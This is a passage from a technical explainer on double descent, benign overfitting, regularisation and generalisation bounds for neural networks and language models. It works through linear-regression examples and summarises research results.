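| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained with SGD | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| German–English translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

Label noise is not always necessary for double descent, but it makes the peak much easier to find. On CIFAR-10 without label noise, ResNet18 showed only a plateau near the threshold. The optimiser also mattered. The convolutional network showed a peak on the same noiseless data when it was trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

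To describe all these peaks with one measure, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which its average training error stays below a small tolerance ε. They conjectured that test error behaves unusually when this number is close to N, the number of training samples. Longer training raises the effective model complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run. Label noise and data augmentation make the training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak towards larger networks. VC dimension cannot explain that shift because it doesn't depend on the labels.

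More data also moves the threshold towards larger models, which can raise the test loss of a model of a given size. Some transformers trained on 18,000 samples had a higher test loss than transformers of the same size trained on 4,000, because the larger data set had brought them closer to the threshold.

The conjecture is imprecise, as its proposers acknowledge. They set ε to 0.1 by rule of thumb and could not say how wide the critical region around the threshold should be. The conjecture predicts roughly where a peak will occur, but it does not predict the peak's height or explain its cause.

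### Why the error peaks when P equals N

We can answer both questions using linear regression. Suppose the labels are y = Xw* + ε, where w* is the vector of true weights and the noise ε has variance σ². When the number of weights P exceeds the number of training examples N, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, because each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, which keeps the weights in the span of those inputs.

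In terms of the singular values dⱼ of X, and the matching directions uⱼ and vⱼ, the fitted weights are

w = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀy / dⱼ) vⱼ

The same formula applies to ordinary least squares when P is below N. The noise contributes uⱼᵀε/dⱼ to the weight along vⱼ, and this contribution has variance σ²/dⱼ². When dⱼ is small, the training inputs barely vary along vⱼ, so fitting the noise there takes a large weight. New inputs may vary much more in that direction, and the large weight then causes large errors in their predictions.

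Small singular values are typical near P = N. If the features are isotropic (uncorrelated and of equal variance, here 1) and their values are independent, the singular values lie roughly between |√N − √P| and √N + √P. For N = 100, the smallest value of d² is about 8.6 at P = 50, 0.26 at P = 90 and 17 at P = 200. Along the weakest direction, the fit therefore multiplies the noise variance by about 0.12 at P = 50, 3.8 at P = 90 and 0.06 at P = 200.

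Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the total for isotropic features. Let s² be the signal strength, the squared length of w*. As P and N grow in a fixed ratio, the expected squared error on new inputs, measured against the noise-free true values, approaches

σ²P/(N − P) when P < N

s²(1 − N/P) + σ²N/(P − N) when P > N

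The terms with σ² are the variance, and both grow without limit as P approaches N. The term with s² is the squared bias. The fitted weights lie in the N-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs, which contains on average only a fraction N/P of the squared length of w*, so the fit loses the rest of the signal.

The table uses s² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and N = 100. Its last column uses a companion formula for the squared norm of the fitted weights.

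| P | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Squared norm of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

These are limiting values. For normally distributed features and exactly 100 samples, the average errors at P = 90 and P = 110 are slightly higher, at 2.50 and 2.87.

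Beyond the threshold, the norm shrinks because extra features let the model spread the fit over more weights. For example, if there is one training example with label y and P features all equal to 1, the minimum-norm fit gives each feature the weight y/P, so the squared norm is y²/P and falls as features are added. Belkin and colleagues illustrate the effect by fitting ten data points with random ReLU features. The fitted curve passed through every point with either 40 or 4,000 features, but the larger model's curve looked much smoother and its scaled norm was about 159, compared with about 695 for the smaller model.

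A small norm does not guarantee good predictions, though. At P = 1,000, the weights in the table are close to zero and the fit has an error of 0.93, only slightly better than the error of 1 from predicting zero for every input.

The same explanation applies to neural networks only under certain conditions. If the parameters barely move during training, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to the parameters. Hastie and colleagues stress that the features in their models are fixed in advance, and that learning the features could change the behaviour of an interpolating model considerably.

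### When the second descent wins

In the example above, the second descent reaches its lowest point at P = 200, where the error is 0.75, three times the error at P = 50. The curve has no first descent, since the error is zero at P = 0 and rises as soon as features are added. The total signal stays at 1, and even the smallest model can represent the whole true function, so each extra feature only adds another weight that noise can distort.

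Real models usually start out without some of the relevant features. Suppose that a share q of the signal lies in these missing features. If they are independent of the features the model has, the missing signal affects the fit exactly as extra noise would. The formulas account for this by replacing σ² with σ² + s²q and s² with s²(1 − q), then adding s²q for the part of the signal that the model cannot predict.

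Hastie and colleagues let q shrink as a power of 1 + P/N. With q = (1 + P/N)⁻² and the other numbers as before, the error starts at 1, falls to 0.93 near P = 20, diverges at P = 100, falls again to 0.84 at P = 300 and then rises slowly back towards 1. This is a full double descent, and the error is slightly lower at P = 300 than at P = 20.

The calculation also suggests why CIFAR-100 can produce a peak without added label noise. A network has to fit any pattern it cannot represent as if it were noise, so Nakkiran and colleagues treat label noise as a stand-in for a harder task.

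Correlated features can help more than isotropic ones. In another model that Hastie and colleagues analyse, the labels depend on a few hidden variables, and every feature is a noisy measurement of those variables. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Here the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, whereas isotropic inputs vary equally in every direction.

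Some claims for overparameterisation omit these conditions. In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) fit polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine wave. Degree 5 is the classical optimum, degree 20 oscillates wildly, and degree 50 does better than degree 20. They conclude that one can overparameterise instead of searching for the best degree. But degree 20 is a weak baseline, and they do not report that degree 50 also beats degree 5.

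### Benign overfitting

Fitting noise exactly can even be almost harmless. Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression, in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020). Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first k:

ρₖ = (Σ μᵢ)/μₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ μᵢ)²/Σ μᵢ², where all sums run over i > k

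Both equal the number of remaining directions if their variances are all the same, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which ρₖ is at least a fixed multiple of N. For well-behaved inputs, the error of the minimum-norm fit approaches the best possible as N grows if three ratios go to zero:

ρ₀/N, k*/N and N/R₍ₖ*₎

The first ratio is small if the total variance of the inputs is modest compared with the variance along their strongest direction. The second requires few strong directions relative to N, so that the data can determine the weights along them. The third requires far more weak directions than samples, with variance spread fairly evenly across those directions.

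For example, with 1,000 samples, 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The weak directions act roughly like a ridge penalty of 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 on the strong ones, where d² is about 1,000, so the fit keeps about 99% of the signal. The weak directions also fit the noise in the training labels, but they spread it over 100,000 tiny weights, so it has little effect on predictions for new inputs.

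Isotropic features fail the first condition because their ρ₀ equals P, which makes ρ₀/N greater than 1 whenever the model is overparameterised. Having many parameters is therefore not enough for benign overfitting, which also depends on how the data's variance is distributed across feature directions.

### Regularisation removes the peak

If small singular values cause the peak, limiting their effect should remove it. Ridge regression does this by replacing the factor 1/dⱼ in the fitted weights with dⱼ/(dⱼ² + α), where the penalty α also reduces the effective degrees of freedom. For isotropic features the best penalty is α = Pσ²/s², which is 25 at P = 100 in the example. Along a direction with dⱼ² = 0.25, this penalty reduces the factor multiplying the noise variance from 4 to about 0.0004.

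With the best penalty at each size, the errors at P = 50, 90, 110, 200 and 1,000 become about 0.18, 0.35, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92. The peak disappears, and each error is lower than without the penalty. Hastie and colleagues prove that tuning the penalty by cross-validation, which uses held-out training examples, does equally well in the limit, so one doesn't need to know σ² or s².

The improvement is largest where the unpenalised fit is worst. In the example with missing features, tuned ridge has its lowest error, about 0.66, near P = 95. Without a penalty, the error there is very large, and the lowest error at any size is 0.84. The second descent reached a lower error than the first in that example, but a regularised model with a third as many parameters has a lower error than either.

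Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, for certain linear models with isotropic data, a tuned ridge penalty keeps test performance from getting worse as either the samples or the parameters increase. They also found that tuning weakened the peak in neural networks. The guarantee does not cover every linear problem. In the missing-features example, where later features carry less and less signal, the error with a tuned penalty rises from 0.66 near P = 95 to 0.78 at P = 300.

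A positive penalty is not always best. In the model with hidden variables, the best penalty tends to zero when P is much larger than N. Explicit regularisation then gives no further benefit, which is similar to benign overfitting.

### The dispute over the horizontal axis

So far the horizontal axis has been the parameter count, which is often a poor measure of complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the second descent comes from using the wrong axis. In the random forest experiment, for example, the axis first counts leaves and then switches to counting trees. Averaging more trees smooths the predictions, so it is debatable whether a forest of twenty trees is more complex than a single tree.

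They proposed an effective number of parameters for new inputs. Many methods predict a weighted sum of the training labels, Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ, where the weights sᵢ depend on the new input. The measure is

N × (average of Σᵢ sᵢ² over new inputs)

This number keeps changing beyond the threshold, unlike the in-sample degrees of freedom. When the double descent curves are plotted against it, they fold back into more conventional shapes.

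In the isotropic example, the average of Σᵢ sᵢ² is the variance divided by σ², so the effective number of parameters is 100 at P = 50, 900 at P = 90 and 1,000 at P = 110. It then drops to 100 at P = 200 and 11 at P = 1,000. Plotting error against this number instead of P splits the curve into two branches, one on each side of the threshold, and the peak becomes the high-complexity end of both. On the overparameterised branch, error has the classical U shape, falling from 0.93 at a complexity of 11 to 0.75 at 100, then rising to 2.59 at 1,000.

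Allerbo and Schön object that a measure of this kind rules out a peak by construction. They prove that if the labels are pure noise of variance τ², the expected squared error on new noisy labels is

τ²(1 + effective parameters/N)

Error is then a linear function of the measure, so it cannot rise and then fall when plotted against it. The proof does not cover labels that contain signal, for which bias also affects the error. In the isotropic example, P = 50 and P = 200 have the same effective number of parameters, but their errors are 0.25 and 0.75. The objection to using the measure as evidence against double descent is still strong. The peak consists almost entirely of variance, so plotting error against a measure of variance must put the peak at the far end of the axis.

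Allerbo and Schön prefer a measure that doesn't involve the labels or the predictions. Feature-similarity complexity compares the feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′) of two randomly drawn inputs:

FC = 1 − average of cos²(angle between φ(x) and φ(x′))

If all inputs have parallel feature vectors, the model can hardly treat them differently and FC is 0. If the vectors are perpendicular, the model can adjust its prediction for one input without affecting the others, and FC is 1. For normally distributed isotropic features, the average of cos² is 1/P, so FC = 1 − 1/P. FC therefore rises with P, so ordering the models by FC or by P gives the same result, and the peak remains.

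To test the measure, they repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues. For random Fourier features and random forests, FC increased along the original axis, and error still showed a second descent when plotted against FC. This suggests that double descent in models with fixed features is not just an artefact of counting parameters.

The results were different for trained networks, whose features change during training. Allerbo and Schön therefore used the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters as features and averaged FC over training, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more. Networks with many hidden neurons had lower complexity than some smaller ones, and double descent disappeared with FC on the horizontal axis. The same happened with gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from a sequence of decision trees.

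They also found a possible flaw in the original MNIST experiment. Belkin and colleagues had started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but used random weights above it. The second descent began exactly where they switched. The switch cannot be the whole explanation, because Belkin and colleagues still saw double descent, with more scatter, when every network started from random weights. So did Allerbo and Schön on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, as long as they plotted error against the number of hidden neurons.

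The network result comes from small experiments that used one hidden layer and 1,000 training images, and estimated FC from 20 of those images. The result also depends on how FC is averaged over training, because FC generally rises during a run and a different weighting could rank the networks differently. For deep networks, the finding is suggestive and needs repeating at larger scale.

Plotting test error against a different measure of complexity does not change any model's error, so the peak can disappear only if the new measure puts the models in a different order. The parameter count is the useful measure for choosing a network's width, because it is known before training. The effective number of parameters is more useful for explaining afterwards why a very wide model avoided overfitting.

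### Does the peak matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that practitioners rarely encounter double descent. Ordinary training includes regularisation, both explicit and through early stopping, and the peak in test error generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They still see value in the research, which has led people to rethink the bias-variance trade-off.

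In the original experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the peak in test error often disappeared when they stopped training at the optimal point. But ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 still showed a peak as network size increased, even with optimal stopping and no added label noise.

People do run into the peak outside deep learning. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed sea surface temperatures at 44,219 points from a small number of sensors. They described each temperature map by 100 patterns learned from past data, so they had to estimate 100 numbers from the sensor readings. Without regularisation, the error spiked near 100 sensors if the readings were noisy or the map contained anything beyond the 100 patterns. Using as many sensors as patterns is common in this field, and Klishin and colleagues call it the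 "worst possible operating point". Regularisation removed the spike.

Large language models have mostly avoided the interpolation threshold because they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves them far from fitting it exactly. This may change as developers run short of new text and make more passes over what they have.

Repeating training data can bring the peak back. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on text in which a small part was repeated many times. Test loss rose midway through training before falling again. In one case, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform like a model half its size, even though 90% of its training text was unique.

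Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied training with little data and plentiful computing power. On 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), adding passes through the data and parameters eventually led to overfitting under the usual settings. When they tuned the regularisation, the best weight decay was about 30 times the standard strength, and test loss then fell steadily as the models grew. Weight decay is the counterpart of the ridge penalty, so the remedy for the linear model also seems to work for language models trained on limited data.

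## How do generalisation bounds measure complexity, and how tight are they?

A generalisation bound guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of training examples, test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with complexity. Bounds based on everything an architecture can compute are vacuous for large networks, since they allow an error rate of 100%. Bounds based on the information needed to describe the trained network can be non-vacuous, though usually for a compressed or randomised version of it. The tightest bounds for ordinary trained networks come within about 8 percentage points of the test error on CIFAR-10, but this is due more to the use of held-out data than to any measure of complexity.

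### Guarantees for a whole class

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data and then tries it on N examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

For N = 50,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the extra term is about half a percentage point. The inequality does not apply to a network's training error, because training selects the network for low error on the training examples.

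The classical solution to this problem is uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to true error for every function in a class at once, so the guarantee holds whichever function training selects. For a class of K functions, one divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among them, which changes the ln(1/δ) term in the bound to ln K + ln(1/δ). For infinite classes, theorists replace ln K with another measure of the class's richness, such as its VC dimension or Rademacher complexity.

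Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match coin tosses on the actual training inputs. Give each example a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a class F,

Rad(F) = average over the signs of max over f in F of (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Let f be the loss of a classifier, with value 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

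test error ≤ training error + 2 Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

If the class can fit any labels, then for every pattern of signs it contains a classifier that is wrong exactly where the sign is +1. About half the signs are +1, so Rad(F) is 1/2 and the bound allows an error of 100%. The networks in the random-label experiments came close to this extreme. Rademacher complexity therefore gives no useful information about the full class of functions such a network can produce, and any better bound has to treat some of those functions differently from others.

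### Norms and margins

One option is to separate networks by the size of their weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖ R ln(W)/(γN) + √(ln(1/δ)/N))

R = (Πᵢ ρᵢsᵢ) × (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

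The symbol Õ hides constants and some logarithms, and i runs over the layers.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| γ | Confidence: the output for the correct class minus the largest other output |
| ‖X‖ | Overall size of the training inputs, which grows like √N |
| sᵢ | The most that layer i's weight matrix can stretch a vector (its spectral norm) |
| ρᵢ | The steepest slope of layer i's activation function, which is 1 for ReLU |
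| bᵢ | Distance of layer i's weights from a reference matrix, such as zero, added up neuron by neuron |
| W | The largest number of inputs or neurons in any layer |

The product of the ρᵢsᵢ limits how far the output can move when the input changes by one unit. If this product is small and the margins are large, small changes in the input cannot change the network's predictions. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, and the width appears only inside a logarithm.

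R must be divided by the margin γ. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any predictions. If the reference matrix is zero, it also multiplies R by 10, so R/γ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states that a margin bound without this normalisation would not be valid.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the generalisation gap, and the normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins cancelled the growth. But by the same measure, CIFAR-100 with true labels looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

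Norm-based bounds are very poor numerical guarantees for deep networks. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a later bound of this type for a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, and got about 3.8 × 10²¹%. Such figures are so large partly because the bounds multiply estimates across layers. If the estimate for each of 18 layers is three times too large, the product is about 390 million times too large.

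Shallow networks avoid this compounding. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) analyse networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden neuron, they multiply the distance its incoming weights have moved from their random starting values by the size of its outgoing weights, then add up the results. This sum can be much smaller than one that uses the size of the incoming weights instead of the distance moved, and Lei and Xie obtain bounds below 100% for highly overparameterised networks. Their proof does not cover deeper networks.

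Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, give bounds that can be calculated before training. If the evaluation data are independent of the training data, the bound shrinks like 1/√N. Otherwise it shrinks like N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs plus outputs. For MNIST, d is 794, so halving this second bound would require 2⁷⁹⁴ times as many images.

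### From parameters to information

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") separate functions by how plausible they were beforehand. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution Q₀ over parameter settings, called the prior. After training, one chooses another distribution Q, called the posterior, that favours settings which fit the data. The theorem is about a stochastic network, which draws new parameters from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

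average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) is the average of ln(Q/Q₀) over settings drawn from Q, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If Q is the prior Q₀ restricted to a region that holds a fraction s of the prior probability, the divergence is ln(1/s). A network in a large region of good settings therefore has a small divergence, much as it has a low learning coefficient.

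A related bound covers a single function h from a list that may be infinite. It gives each function the share δQ₀(h) instead of an equal share of δ, and the complexity term becomes √((ln(1/Q₀(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2N)). If the prior Q₀ gives probability 2⁻ᵇ to a function whose description takes b bits, then ln(1/Q₀(h)) is b ln 2, so the size of the function's compressed file can be used to measure its complexity.

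The table applies the PAC-Bayes formula with N = 50,000 and 95% confidence.

| Information in the trained network | Nats | Added to the error |
|---|---|---|
| One million parameters at 32 bits each | 22,180,710 | 14.9 |
| One million parameters at 1 bit each | 693,147 | 2.63 |
| 50,000 random ten-way labels | 115,129 | 1.07 |
| A divergence of 5,000 nats | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| A divergence of 500 nats | 500 | 0.07 |

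The bound is vacuous if the added error is 1 or more. The description must fit into about 18 kilobytes to keep the added error below 1, and into about 180 bytes to keep it to 0.1. No compression method can achieve even the first for a network that has memorised the random labels, because the labels alone take 115,129 nats (about 21 kilobytes). The description can be much shorter with true labels, so this kind of bound, unlike the Rademacher complexity of the full class, can distinguish the two cases.

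Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, showed that the divergence can be small enough in practice. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They placed a bell curve with its own width around each trained weight and centred the prior on the random starting weights. They then used gradient descent to adjust the curves' centres and widths to minimise the bound. If a weight could vary without harming the predictions, its bell curve could widen, which lowered the divergence.

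For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about a sixtieth of a bit per parameter. The bound on test error was 16.1%, calculated with a form of the theorem that is sharper than the square-root formula when errors are small. The stochastic network's actual test error was about 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

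A prior may also depend on some of the data if the bound is computed on the rest. This makes the bounds much tighter but changes what the divergence measures. Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 60–70% of the CIFAR-10 training set, built the prior from it, and then trained a stochastic network on the remaining images. The divergence was only 1.62 nats, and the bound was 14.04% for a test error of 11.33%. The network contains more than 1.62 nats of information about CIFAR-10, but nearly all of it was already in the prior.

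### Compressing the network

Other researchers have shortened the network's description directly. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved that trained networks have smaller approximations because they tolerate noise in their internal signals. Their generalisation guarantee covered only the approximation, but Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) extended it to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization*.

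Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used a standard compression procedure to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds at a practical scale in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, but they describe these bounds as "far from tight". They estimate that for a sharp bound, a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet would need to shrink to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size they achieved. At that size, with 1.28 million training images, the description-length formula gives a test error of at most 36%, compared with the actual 30%.

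Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks further by training them in a small random subspace. The parameters are θ₀ + Az, where θ₀ is a random starting point and A is a random matrix. Both can be regenerated from a short seed, so only the short vector z has to be learned, rounded and stored. On MNIST, this lowered the error bound for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, from about 46% to 11.6%, compared with a test error of about 1%.

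Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the CIFAR-10 bound from the 2022 paper as 58.2% in *Escaping Parameter Space*, while Wilson cites 16.6% from the same paper. The lower figure probably comes from a prior that depends on part of the training data. If so, only the 58.2% bound reflects all the information needed to describe what the network learned.

### Language models

Language models add two difficulties. Their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, has no upper limit, and the tokens in a document are not independent.

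Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first problem by mixing a small amount α of uniform guessing into the model's probabilities, which caps the loss at ln(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens. They treated whole documents as the independent samples and compressed the models with low-rank updates and random subspaces. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters, and larger models had better bounds. But the compression was so severe that the models covered by the bounds generated poor text.

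Treating each token, rather than each document, as a data point provides far more data. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) does this using martingales, which allow each token to depend on earlier ones. This approach requires much milder compression and gives non-vacuous bounds for compressed models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which produces good text.

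Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bound. For a model with P parameters stored at b bits each and trained on T tokens, the complexity is approximately C = (P/T) b ln 2, and

test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 45 tokens. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary gives a loss of about 11 nats.

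They evaluated the bound on Pythia models of different sizes, leaving out the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not round properly. The guarantee and the training loss both improved with size. Some of the terms added to the training loss also shrank a little, because predictions became less variable and rounding did less damage, but the largest, C ln V and √(2C), stayed about the same.

The bound holds for the smoothed and rounded model. It keeps the contexts from the training text fixed and considers only redrawing each next token, so it does not directly cover new documents. With 20 training tokens per parameter, these models are not overparameterised if tokens count as samples, although they have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The result therefore doesn't show why a network with more parameters than samples generalises.

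A second measure in the same paper is based on training loss instead of the parameter count. A hypothetical sender and receiver start with identical models. The sender encodes each token using the current model, and both then train on it. By the end, the receiver has the data and the trained model, and the message length equals the total loss during training. Subtracting the length needed to encode the data with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of P. It was larger than the rounded file size for every model tested, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to become the smaller of the two at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

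### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found cases in which uniform convergence bounds are nearly vacuous even when the class of functions is restricted as far as possible. They included only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which had test error below a small ε, but uniform convergence still could not guarantee an error better than 1 − ε.

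A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let each input contain a weak signal, equal to the label y = ±1 times a number a, and a random noise vector z with 100,000 entries and length close to 1. Take N = 1,000 examples and a² = 1/(2N). One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For a new input, the classifier's output times the correct label is then proportional to

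Na² + y Σᵢ yᵢ(zᵢ·z) ≈ 0.5 ± 0.1

The noise contributes little because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A wrong answer requires a negative value, which happens less than once in a million inputs.

Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping its signal and label, gives a mirrored set. Each zᵢ contributed about +1 to the result for its original example but contributes about −1 for the mirrored one. The result is now 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the classifier gets all 1,000 mirrored examples wrong. The mirrored set was exactly as likely to occur as the original. So for almost any training set, gradient descent could have trained on the mirrored set instead and produced a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every original example wrong. That classifier's error on the original training set differs from its test error by nearly 1, so training and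 test error are not uniformly close.

Two-sided convergence fails in this construction, since it also requires that training error not be far above test error. A one-sided bound still holds, but only trivially, because all the classifiers are assumed to have low test error, which is what the bound was meant to prove.

The result does not contradict an older theorem that learning is possible only if uniform convergence holds. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain how a particular algorithm performs on a particular source of data.

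A more constructive reply is to prove a bound for a simpler stand-in classifier, then add the rate at which it disagrees with the full classifier to bound the full classifier's error. In the example, removing the noise part of the weights leaves a classifier that uses only the signal. This stand-in gets both the original and the mirrored examples right, and almost always agrees with the full classifier on new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument thus rules out applying two-sided uniform convergence directly to the trained networks in their examples, but not every proof that uses it somewhere.

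### Tighter bounds from held-out data

Bazinet and colleagues turned the stand-in idea into a practical method. If a surrogate model has a proven bound, then

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement needs new inputs but no labels. The network itself can have any architecture and any training procedure.

Göring and colleagues' surrogate needs no training of its own. It represents each image by the last hidden layer's output and classifies a new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in that representation. They split the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each with one part left out. The bound adds three rates, each with an allowance for finite samples: the neighbour vote's error on the omitted part, its disagreement with the extra network, and the extra network's disagreement with the full one.

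The table compares bounds for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The first five rows give bounds from Bazinet and colleagues that hold with 99% confidence, and the last row gives one from Göring and colleagues that holds with 95% confidence.

| Method | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the weights | 5.8% | 3.8 × 10²¹% |
| Partition of the input space | 5.8% | 90.6% |
| Compressed surrogate | 5.8% | 35.1% |
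| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 5.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Nearest neighbours in the representation | 4.7% | 13.0% |

For ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where the test error was 19.4%. Göring and colleagues know of no earlier non-vacuous bound on CIFAR-100 for an unmodified network. The method gave poor bounds for networks that had learned less well. For example, a small vision transformer with a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100 had a bound of 99.3%.

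These guarantees are valid for real networks, but the best ones hardly measure complexity. The guarantee for the surrogate trained on a random subset comes from the training images left out of that subset, which serve as a test set. The compressed surrogate took only about 30 bytes to describe, but it started from a network already trained on half the data, and those bytes barely improved that network.

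The nearest-neighbour bound also depends on held-out data. Checking each extra network directly on the labelled images it had not seen would give a tighter bound than going through its neighbours. For comparison, applying Hoeffding's inequality to a labelled test set of 10,000 images would bound the ResNet-50's error at about 5.5%.

Comparing the network with the neighbour vote does help to show where errors come from. When Göring and colleagues varied the width of ResNet18, the vote's error fell steadily as the network grew, even with label noise, while its disagreement with the network peaked near the interpolation threshold. In these experiments, the double descent peak therefore came mainly from how the final linear layer used the representation.

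They also added a penalty that pushed the representations of images in the same class apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell towards chance. This is evidence that grouping representations by class helps networks generalise, though the penalty may have changed other properties too.

### Do the measures rank networks correctly?

A loose bound could still be useful if it were lower for networks that generalise better. In Dziugaite and Roy's results, however, the bound rose from 16.1% for a network with 471,000 parameters to 22.3% for one with 2.4 million, while the original networks' test error fell from 1.8% to 1.5%.

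Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and tested more than 40 measures taken from theory and experiments. Some measures looked promising, and others failed surprisingly. Bazinet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that norm-based measures can correlate negatively with generalisation.

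A measure can correlate well with generalisation error on average and still fail consistently in some settings, so Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) looked at the worst cases in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They made 1.6 million comparisons using 24 measures, checking whether each measure changed in the same direction as the generalisation error. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental setting.

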